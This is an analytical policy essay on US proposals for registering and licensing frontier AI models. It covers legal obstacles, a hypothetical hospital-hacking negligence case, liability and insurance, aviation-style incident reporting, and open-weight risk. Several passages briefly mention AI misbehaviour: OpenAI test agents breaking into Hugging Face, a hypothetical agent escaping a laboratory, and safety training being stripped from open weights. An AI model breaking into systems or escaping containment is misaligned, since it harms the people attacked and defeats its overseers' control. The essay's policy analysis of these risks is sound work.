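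The other is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan developed from their June draft. It would create the first federal registry of frontier developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The registry would be public, and larger developers would have to disclose who owns them. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the Secretary as able to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, so the power could reach models that the 2024 bill would have missed.

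The FRONTIER Act would also require licences for private "independent verification organisations", which would judge whether the very largest developers' safety practices were good enough. Smaller developers would face lighter checks.

| Proposal | Grounds for stopping a model | When officials could act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues, 2023 | Missing, inadequate or deceptive entry | Once the duty to register applies | Proposal only |
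| McKernon and colleagues, 2024 | No registration | Once the duty to register applies | Proposal only |
| Romney bill, 2024 | Insufficiently reduced weapons or cyber risks | Before release | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Refusal to take part in testing | Before release | Not enacted |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Government judges the model unsafe | Before release | Not enacted; talks stalled in September |
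| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency such as loss of control | During the emergency | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | During development or deployment | Not enacted |

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, added a set of principles in October. Under them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would test the models continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Systems with dangerous capabilities would get closer review. Cantwell has not yet said whether officials could block a model that failed, and a committee aide said negotiators would settle the penalties later.

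### Enforcing a licence as training gets cheaper

Narayanan and colleagues' main objection to licensing was that, as the cost of training a model with a given ability falls, a government would need "increasingly draconian global surveillance" to stop unlicensed developers.

Licensing depends much more on near-perfect compliance than a registry does. Suppose inspectors have a 98% chance of stopping any one developer from releasing a dangerous model without permission. With five developers, the chance of stopping all of them is 0.98^5, or about 90%. With 200, it is 0.98^200, or less than 2%. On average, four of the 200 would get through, and if one of them published its model's weights, anyone could use the dangerous capability. A registry that missed the same four developers would still include the other 196, or 98% of the total.

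To keep the licence effective, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller computing clusters, including ones in other countries. The 2024 bill applied to foreign models that Americans could use, but an American agency has little power over a model stored on a foreign server. It could punish companies that used the model openly, although this would do little to deter criminals.

Supporters can reply that a licence would be useful even if it worked only for a while. If it kept a dangerous ability from the public for a year, hospitals and power companies could repair their systems in that time. Officials could also license only the most advanced models and release older ones from control as defences improved, which would keep the number of developers who need a licence small. This argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, because defenders can often fix a flaw once they know about it. It is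 less convincing for biological weapons, where a year may not be long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. In that case the government would have to keep extending the licence to cheaper models or accept that the protection was temporary.

By recording how quickly other developers match each leading model, a registry could help officials decide whether to require licences. If the delay shrank from 15 months to three, a licence would provide too little time to justify much surveillance.

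### Deciding which models are safe enough

An official who licenses models needs a standard for passing or failing them. The 2024 bill gave the new office one year to design its test. The office was to measure how much easier a frontier model made it to create a biological or other threat than it would be without one. Testers could estimate this by giving similar groups the same task, with and without the model, and comparing the results. Such experiments are slow, and testers can't safely ask volunteers to complete the most dangerous steps, so they have to use substitutes for those steps.

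Even a fairly good test would block many harmless models if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and the test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. For every 20 models tested, it would fail an average of 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked models would be harmless. Officials could review every failure, which would reduce mistakes but make developers wait longer.

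The government has already had to make such a decision without an agreed standard. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call, Anthropic said the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software weaknesses and show how to exploit them. The order restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably identify them, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

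*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, said that Anthropic disputed the danger because rival models could do the same things, and that there was no neutral way to settle the matter. That is a good argument for collecting comparable test results before the next dispute. With a common test and a registry of its results, officials could have checked within a day whether rival models had the same ability. The dispute is also an argument for a kind of licensing, because the government restricted a model without a licence law, a published standard or a set procedure for deciding. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes that the Commerce Department's testing centre examine models before release and approve only the safer ones, so that a company would at least know beforehand who would decide.

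Cantwell's plan to write standards before enforcing them seems more sensible, because a test officials adopt in a hurry may be hard to change once companies have built their products to pass it. But standards will take time to write, and a company could release several generations of models in the meantime.

### Who gains from a licence

Licensing could protect the companies that already lead the industry. During a 90-day review, an established developer can keep selling its previous model, while a new company whose only product is under review has nothing to sell. If the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold each year, a competitor could match the waiting model with about 43% less compute by the end of the review. Large companies can also pay for lawyers and testers more easily, and many of the experts an agency wants to hire will have worked for them.

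The sponsors of the 2024 bill recognised the danger and said that new requirements should not keep out new entrants, but they didn't exempt small companies. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts companies below a revenue threshold, and the FRONTIER Act has tiers. These provisions help newcomers but leave a gap if a small, efficient company builds a dangerous model. Legislators could narrow the gap by having the government pay for the testing, so that small companies faced the same standard as large ones without the same costs.

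Officials could also misuse their licensing power against a company they disliked. A written standard, published reasons for each decision and a quick appeal to a court would make this harder. Companies have fewer such protections when the government relies on informal pressure, so some developers might prefer a clear licensing law to the present arrangement.

### Free speech and the powers of agencies

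In the United States, a court might treat a licence requirement for releasing a model as a restriction on speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines this question in detail and concludes that licensing could survive a challenge. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development, so this is the optimistic view from the side that supports licensing.

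The main precedent concerns Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as a student. The government treated such software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Bernstein argued that this prevented him from teaching and publishing his work, and a federal district court ruled in 1996 that software was a form of speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code, which people write and read, from object code, which instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other courts.

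Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Weights are long lists of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning, so they resemble object code more than a research paper. Requiring a licence to release weights would therefore be easier to defend than banning explanations of how to train the model. The Amendment probably also protects text that people use a model to write, which gives opponents of licensing another argument.

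If a court decided that releasing a model was speech, a licence would count as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts almost always reject a direct ban on publishing particular information unless the threat is direct, immediate and irreparable. They are less hostile to administrative licensing with proper safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films, the Supreme Court required a short, fixed period for the decision and prompt review by a court. The 2024 bill's process, which could last 280 days inside the Commerce Department, would look vulnerable under that standard. The more recent Senate draft comes closer to meeting it, because companies could challenge a decision in federal court.

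An agency would also need clear authority from Congress to require licenses. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to give clear authorization before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance. If officials running a registry reinterpreted a duty to file as a duty to get permission, developers would have a strong case for overturning the rule. Mark and Scher see slow agency rulemaking as the larger obstacle to licensing, since a rule might be out of date by the time it took effect.

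AI licensing has been compared with the way American agencies approve aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants. The nuclear example is the most relevant to a registry of training runs, because a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. An AI regulator could require one permit to start a very large run and another to release the model. Only a registry that requires advance notice of runs would give officials the information they need for the first permit. A registry of training runs could therefore lead to earlier and more intrusive licensing than a registry of finished models.

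### A registry in place of safeguards

Some campaigners worry that Congress will create a registry and do nothing else. In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They called for those standards and for compulsory independent audits.

Politicians could use a registry to show that they had acted on AI while leaving companies free to behave as before. Companies might advertise their models as "government registered", and customers could easily think somebody had checked them. The risk is greater if a federal law also overrides state laws, as the Senate draft would. The campaigners asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. If a federal registry replaced Illinois's compulsory audits, officials might have less reliable information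 even if the registry gave them more entries.

Testing can also become a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposed framework that would require the Commerce Department's centre to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. Developers could release their models if the centre missed its deadline, so with too few staff, models could come out before testing was finished. If five developers each submitted six models a year, and each model took one team a month to evaluate, the centre would need only two and a half teams working all year. However, it currently has no permanent leader.

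The FRONTIER Act would give officials a good deal of information and an emergency power, but, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, they could act only on large events. An official who read that a developer had twice failed its own security tests might have no grounds for an emergency order. Legislators could add intermediate powers, such as requiring an outside expert to repeat the test or the developer to write a plan for fixing the problem. These would make a registry more useful without requiring developers to get permission for every release.

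### How likely is the slide?

The 2023 reporting requirement ended without leading to a licence, but it influenced later proposals, so opponents of licensing had some reason to fear it. The 2024 bill used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations a second for data centres, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill also uses 10^26. Once officials have defined which models must be reported, legislators seem to find it convenient to copy the definition into stricter bills.

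The June 2026 order shows how strongly a government can resist licensing. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) notes that the order expressly rejected mandatory licensing or advance clearance. Yet in the same month the administration restricted the two Anthropic models under export law, after the discovery of a specific weakness. A registry played no part in that decision. Alarming events have done far more than accumulated records to create support for blocking models. The AI Kill Switch Act followed the attack on Hugging Face, and the September revival of older bills followed public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

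China is the best example of a filing requirement that turned into a permission requirement. Its regulators first had companies file after launch, then introduced a process for generative AI that companies must complete before launch. But Chinese regulators could extend their own powers quickly, without a vote in a divided legislature.

Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and one objection can defeat an attempt to pass a bill without a full debate. Cruz blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill this way in September, as Belmore reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, so they will run the committees from January 2027. That improves the prospects of Cantwell's standards and of a registry. But Trump could veto a licensing law, and overriding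 him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

An American registry is therefore unlikely to turn into a licensing requirement gradually or by accident. Congress might well create such a requirement after a disaster, whether or not a registry existed by then. If one did, Congress could at least base the rules on several years of evidence instead of copying whatever threshold already existed.

Legislators who want the information without creating a licence could write a statute that lets officials refuse or remove an entry only if it is incomplete or false, and requires them to accept a complete one within a few days. That would protect developers more firmly than the June order, which the next president could revoke as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

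## Should registry entries be used to establish liability?

Even if officials cannot block a model, a registry could affect its developer, because people harmed by the model may want to use its entry in court. Narayanan and colleagues expected that a registry might lead to liability. They opposed it for model developers but thought it much easier to justify for companies that put AI into products.

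Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. But few precedents show who pays when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful its developer has to be.

### How a lawsuit would work

In an ordinary negligence case, the person suing has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, and that this lack of care caused their injury. Each of these depends partly on what the developer could have foreseen. It may have to guard against a danger that its own testers found, but not one that nobody could have expected.

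Suppose Birch, one of the invented developers from the six-run example, finishes its large run in month 24. In month 25 it reports to the registry that testers got the model to break into a copy of a hospital network in 12 of 40 attempts, with its safeguards on. Birch adds a filter, doesn't repeat the test, and releases the model in month 26. In month 28 a criminal gang uses the model to shut down a real hospital's computers. Surgeons have to postpone an operation, and the patient suffers a permanent injury and sues Birch.

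| What the patient must show | What the entry contributes | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Evidence that Birch knew hospitals were at risk | A ruling that developers owe care to strangers whom criminals harm with a model |
| Breach | The test result, and the lack of a second test | The cost of a better safeguard |
| Causation | The technique the model used in the test | Proof that the gang used Birch's model and that a better filter would have stopped it |
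| Foreseeability | A dated record of a very similar attack | Very little |

A well-known test for breach comes from the judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. By that test, Birch was careless if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the loss

Suppose that a six-week delay to improve the filter and repeat the test would have cost Birch $3 million, and that an attack like this one does $80 million of harm. If the delay would have cut the chance of an attack from 10% to 4%, it would have prevented 0.06 × $80 million = $4.8 million of expected harm, and Birch should have waited. If it would have cut the chance from 4% to 1%, it would have prevented only $2.4 million, and Birch's decision was reasonable. We can't tell from the entry which of these is right, because a success rate of 12 in 40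 shows what the model can do when someone asks, not how many gangs will ask.

Causation would probably be the hardest part to prove. Birch could argue that the gang would have succeeded anyway with another company's model, and this argument would be fairly strong if the registry showed that three other models on sale had done equally well in similar tests. The other entries could also show what a reasonable developer does. If Alder had found the same weakness and held its model back until a second test went well, Birch would struggle to call its own haste normal.

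Birch would also point out that criminals attacked the hospital. Courts often hold that a deliberate crime by someone else relieves the defendant of responsibility, though they are less likely to do so when the defendant should have guarded against that kind of crime. The Institute for Law & AI warned senators in a statement that existing law will do too little to deter malicious misuse of AI. A registry entry would be most valuable in this kind of case, because it could show that the developer had foreseen the crime.

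The patient could instead argue that the model was a defective product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a chatbot and a minor's suicide, in which the court let such a claim proceed and held that the app could be a product. Because courts have been inconsistent about software, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, lists factors that bear on whether a frontier model is defective. The institute's companion proposal, *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026), would make developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of a defect. What Birch knew would then matter much less, but the victims would still have to show that Birch's model caused the harm.

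### Getting hold of the entry

The patient could not get a copy of the entry by asking officials. The Federal Register notice confirmed that the Defense Production Act's secrecy rules would have covered filings under the 2024 federal proposal. In New York, the state's public-records exemption would block a similar request.

These rules restrain officials, but the patient can seek the documents from Birch instead. In an American lawsuit each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Birch would normally have to hand over the test results and the emails about them, and perhaps its own copy of the filing. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that the law keeping census returns secret did not protect the copies a company had kept. Congress amended the census law the next year to protect them. A registry law without a similar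 clause could leave developers' copies open to discovery, although a judge could limit who read the sensitive parts.

Confidentiality matters more before the lawsuit starts. A claimant has to set out plausible facts before discovery begins, and this patient may not know that the gang used Birch's model, let alone that the model had done worryingly well in a hacking test. A public list of tests and results would help the patient do this. State officials are better placed than the patient because New York's oversight office can share reports with other government bodies, probably including the attorney general.

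### The case for using entries

Because Birch filed its entry before the attack, a court could see what the company knew at the time without relying on anyone's memory. Careful developers would benefit too. If Birch had repeated the test and the model had failed to break in, its lawyers would want to show the jury the entry.

Claimants can also use a registry to find out whom to sue, which is harder when a shop or bank has built its product on another company's model, or when the developer is abroad. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 US Senate bill, combines liability for developers with compulsory registration of foreign AI providers. It would also classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Sen. Josh Hawley's office.

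Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the most ambitious case for liability. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) was a reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil argues that liability deals with the central problem directly, by making developers bear the cost of the risks they impose on others. But current American law falls short, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, because victims have to prove negligence and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation.

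Weil wants punitive damages because a developer could never pay for the worst outcomes. An essay by Weil in Noema imagines a system that kills a million people. The claims would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care if the death toll might be higher still. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would therefore charge developers for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident shows that they had been running it. In a simplified form:

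punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm ÷ chance of a smaller accident that leads to a successful claim

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, and a court values each life at $10 million. The expected harm is one death, or $10 million. If the model also has a one-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, the developer would owe $10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion after such an accident, on top of compensation.

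No court could know either probability with much confidence. Registry entries would give a court a starting point, such as how often comparable models had failed similar tests, but a tenfold error in the chance of catastrophe would still mean a tenfold error in the damages.

Insurers need similar information to set prices. Weil's framework would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grew, according to Harvard College (2026), so someone would have to measure those capabilities. An insurer that expects a 2% yearly chance of a $50 million claim has to charge at least $1 million a year, and at least $2.5 million if the chance is 5%. With few past claims to go on, an insurer might charge careful and careless developers the same. A developer could show its entry to an insurer even if the registry were confidential, and officials could confirm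 that the copy matched the one on file. If skipping the second test added $1.5 million to Birch's premium, Birch might decide to run it.

However, insurance would not cover the worst cases. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a share filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers also rely on their customers' losses being mostly unrelated, but a single flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers at once.

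### A duty of care in federal law

Congress could settle whether developers owe a duty at all. In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) reported on a bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026. It would create a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

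Registry entries would be an obvious form of proof if the commerce secretary asked developers to show that they were taking reasonable steps. The secretary could also send government auditors to test developers' products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). But it was unclear what would count as "reasonable", and Trump suggested that existing powers were enough.

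A duty that the commerce secretary enforces would not necessarily give Birch's patient a right to sue. The draft's override of state AI laws could leave victims worse off if it extended to ordinary negligence claims, which mostly rest on state law.

Other proposals would help victims more directly. A Senate draft from March 2026 would impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Trahan's CLAIM Act, an October draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That month, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability for the developers and operators of AI agents that hack into computers (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers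 say*, 2026). More proposals may follow in January, since *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the incoming majority is working on company liability.

### Why developers might test less and write less

If liability depends on what a developer could foresee, Birch's entry is about the best evidence a claimant could have. If Birch lost such a case, its lawyers might tell its testers to run only the tests the law requires and to describe the results as vaguely as the law allows. Birch's next entry might record that "some network tasks" needed "further study", and officials would learn less from the registry.

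Negligence law partly counters this, because it also covers what a company should have known. If most developers test for hacking and Birch doesn't, the patient can argue that skipping the test was careless, and a compulsory "not tested" box would prove that Birch skipped it. The threat of lawsuits should therefore do little to discourage standard tests. It could do much more to discourage optional work, such as an experiment nobody else has tried or a memo about an agent that nearly escaped, and researchers may first notice a new danger through such work.

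Strict liability would reduce the advantage of staying ignorant. If Birch had to pay whether or not it knew of the weakness, it would gain little in court by not testing for it, and testing might help it prevent the harm. But the punitive damages Weil proposes could restore some of that advantage, because they would depend on how likely a catastrophe had been, and a developer's own high estimates of the risk would be evidence of that.

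Companies might also focus on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the catastrophic risk behind them. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and suggests basing punitive damages heavily on how far preventing the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges that liability works poorly for a catastrophe that is unlikely to follow smaller accidents. Liability also can't sensibly make a leading laboratory pay for harm caused by rivals rushing to catch up.

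A lawsuit in November 2026 showed how quickly a company's disclosures can become evidence. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and two other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their claim rests on California's unfair competition law and seeks a court order instead of compensation, so it depends less on tracing one injury to one model than the patient's case does.

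Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. In their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Anthropic filed its warning about insurance two days before the groups sued.

These statements are weaker evidence of carelessness than Birch's entry would be, because they show only that the companies consider AI dangerous in general, not that a particular model did badly in a particular test. Executives may still speak less freely after reading their own words in a complaint. Anthropic's share filing suggests this effect has a limit, because American securities law also punishes companies for hiding serious risks from investors. Heavy penalties for omissions could similarly push developers to disclose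 risks in registry entries, though companies often respond to such pressure with pages of generic warnings.

Developers can also be sued for being cautious. A September 2026 lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A developer that had delayed a model after talking to its rivals might hesitate to record the reason in the registry.

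### What pilots get in return for candour

Aviation officials faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which can't punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

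NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System's database. The FAA can't use the report to punish the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it generally waives the penalty for someone who reported within 10 days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no other violation in the past five years.

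Pilots, controllers and others have sent NASA more than two million reports, so the bargain clearly attracts them. It is harder to show how many crashes the reports prevented. Airline deaths have fallen since the 1970s, but aircraft, radar and training have also improved. NASA also can't tell from voluntary reports how common a problem is, because some people report far more readily than others.

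Denmark provides a clearer comparison. In 2001 it made incident reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and guaranteed them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together roughly tripled. Many incidents had probably gone unreported before, since controllers are unlikely to have suddenly become so much more careless. Because the duty to report and the protection began together, the figures don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

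AI developers would be harder to protect than pilots. A pilot who reports an incident to NASA is hard to identify among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a handful of companies could have filed a report about an agent escaping from a frontier laboratory. The American scheme also protects pilots from FAA penalties but not from private lawsuits, which developers may fear most.

The federal task force has taken a tougher approach than NASA. Eastland reports that after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the task force warned companies about delayed notification. The warning offered companies no protection in return for notifying promptly.

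### Protecting reports without protecting carelessness

A legislature could encourage full entries by making compliance a defence, so that a developer who followed the registry's rules could not be found negligent. How much protection compliance deserves depends on what officials have checked. The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction for medical devices. In 2008 it barred many state-law claims over devices that the FDA had approved after a full safety review. In 1996 it had allowed claims over a device that the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one. A registry office that accepts every complete entry has checked even less, so a complete entry should not defeat an injured person's claim. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by Ball (2025), would combine transparency requirements with a stronger role for ordinary common-law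 claims.

Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed limited immunity for developers that are open about their systems, in cases where professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work. According to NBC News, the immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. If a law offered Birch the same immunity, the patient would argue that releasing the model after 12 successful break-ins, without a second test, was reckless. Birch's honest entry would help it qualify for immunity, but it would also help the patient show that the immunity should not apply.

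Keeping two separate files would be a better solution. The main registry would hold the facts a court might need: who made the model, which tests the developer planned, the results, and when it released the model. Claimants could use these like any other evidence. Reports of near misses and early worries among staff would go in a second file, which claimants could not use in court. Similarly, under American law, claimants seeking damages after an air crash can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, but they can use its investigators' factual reports.

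Legal protection for a near-miss report should cover the report itself, not the events it describes. Otherwise a developer could keep an embarrassing test out of court by mentioning it in a report. A plaintiff could still demand the original test records and question the testers. A filing deadline, like the 10 days allowed in aviation, would discourage companies from waiting to see whether an incident became public before reporting it.

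The office that keeps the second file should have no power to punish developers. The Commerce Department's testing centre has the right expertise, but its informal ties to the White House might make companies reluctant to report their mistakes to it.

This arrangement could also work alongside Weil's punitive damages. Aviation's protection does not cover accidents, and Weil's damages apply only after someone has been harmed and won a claim. A law could therefore protect a developer that promptly reported an agent's harmless escape, but still expose it to heavy damages if it did not fix the flaw and the next escape hurt someone.

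## How could a registry support openness?

Narayanan and colleagues thought that licensing and developer liability would both harm openness. They suggested that a registry could instead help protect the likely targets of attack, enforce competition law and give more researchers access to computing power, which would suit openness better. They didn't explain how registry entries would help with any of these, and the connection is stronger for some than for others.

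People value open models for practical reasons. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and researchers can study its inner workings. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, closed models failed to help Hugging Face defend itself, so it used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*.

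### Why licensing and liability weigh more on open developers

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open model has none of these controls over copies that other people run. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, notes that the French company Mistral published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

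Safeguards built into the weights can also be removed. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, explain that someone can undo a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples, and can get the model itself to write them. One skilled team can then share the altered model with people who couldn't have made it themselves. Z.ai, a company that publishes open models, acknowledges this problem in the framework, which it wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

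Suppose a licence requires developers to stop anyone who tries to use their model for hacking. A closed developer could comply imperfectly, but an open one couldn't comply at all. An order to switch a model off would have the same problem. Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) covers the AI Kill Switch Act. If officials used the Act against an open developer, the developer could close only its own website.

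Liability also lasts longer for open developers. If criminals use a closed model to do $2 million of damage a month, and the developer cuts them off after two months, it is liable for $4 million. If the model is open and the criminals keep using it for three years, the total is $72 million. Narayanan and colleagues concluded that serious enough liability "would amount to a ban on releasing model weights."

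A developer that gives its model away earns little from the hospitals and researchers who use it, so full liability would leave it paying for the harms of openness while receiving few of the gains. This weakens the argument that a developer whose choices cause more harm should pay more.

### Warning the people who will be attacked

Narayanan and colleagues doubted that governments could keep capable AI away from criminals. They preferred to list the ways criminals might use it and protect each target, which they called defending attack surfaces. Defenders could use a registry to learn how much time they have to prepare.

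That time is short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability since January 2026, and six to seven months behind in hacking. In October 2026, its researchers tested GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, on Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each.

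Suppose that Alder, the invented closed developer from the six-run example, finishes training a model in January, finds that it can do the same kind of thing to hospital software, and releases it in April. If open models catch up six or seven months after the release, anyone will be able to download a model with that ability by October or November. Officials who read Alder's test results in January would have nine or ten months to warn software makers. Without naming Alder, they could advise companies to deliver each fix to users as soon as they publish it.

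The Firefox result complicates one of Narayanan and colleagues' arguments. They pointed out that automated tools for finding flaws have historically helped defenders more than attackers, because software makers can fix their programs before selling them. That is still an advantage, but a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Hospitals that take months to install updates may therefore need more help installing them than finding flaws.

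A registry could also help officials decide what to pay for first. The most urgent target isn't always the one that AI will threaten soonest, because some defences take much longer to build:

spare time = time until the ability spreads − time needed to prepare

Test results from closed developers could help officials estimate when open models will gain dangerous abilities, and whether there is enough time to prepare. If open models will be able to attack hospital software in six months and hospitals need four to prepare, there are two months to spare. If open models will give serious help with pathogens in 18 months, and companies that sell synthetic DNA need 24 to start screening their customers properly, the screening will be six months late even if work starts today, so it should get money now. Hospitals and DNA companies would have to provide the preparation times.

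A registry would do little to counter disinformation. Narayanan and colleagues argued that nobody needs AI to spread false claims, and that the larger danger is that people will stop trusting true ones. They supported the Biden order's plan for the federal government to authenticate its own digital content, which it can do without knowing who is training which models.

### Competition and public computing

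Competition officials often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. Measured by share of training compute, the finished runs in the six-run example score about 3,900, and Birch's planned run would raise that to about 4,800.

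Those scores would be poor evidence in court, because a share of computing isn't a share of sales. They also overstate the problem where weights are open, since any number of companies can compete using Cedar's models. The entries on ownership and cloud providers would probably be more useful. They might reveal, for instance, that a cloud company with a large stake in Alder also rents machines to Cedar and could quietly raise the price. Narayanan and colleagues listed exclusive partnerships between AI developers and big technology companies among the arrangements that might concern competition officials. The law would have to let those officials see confidential entries, and companies would resist that.

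The Biden order also directed the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power they couldn't otherwise afford. Narayanan and colleagues welcomed the pilot but thought it fell far short of the well-funded public effort they wanted, which would build open models as good as the leading commercial ones.

Registry entries could help such a programme choose projects. Cedar's entries record no test for biological misuse, so officials could offer computing time to a university willing to run one with the safeguards removed. Fine-tuning a model trained with 10^25 operations would usually take at most 10^23 operations, which would cost about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. A $10 million fund could pay for the computing in about 140 such projects, though not for the experts to run them.

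### How much danger an open model adds

All these uses assume that the model will be released openly. Whether it should be depends largely on marginal risk, the harm people could do with an open model beyond what they could already do without it. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from three alternatives: similar closed models, other technology such as search engines and small models, and existing open models.

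The choice of comparison can greatly change the answer. Suppose novices using Cedar's new model, with its safeguards removed, complete a simulated hacking task 30% of the time.

| What the novices could use instead | Success rate | What Cedar's model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary software | 10% | 20 percentage points |
| Closed models with their safeguards on | 18% | 12 percentage points |
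| Open models already released, with safeguards removed | 24% | 6 percentage points |

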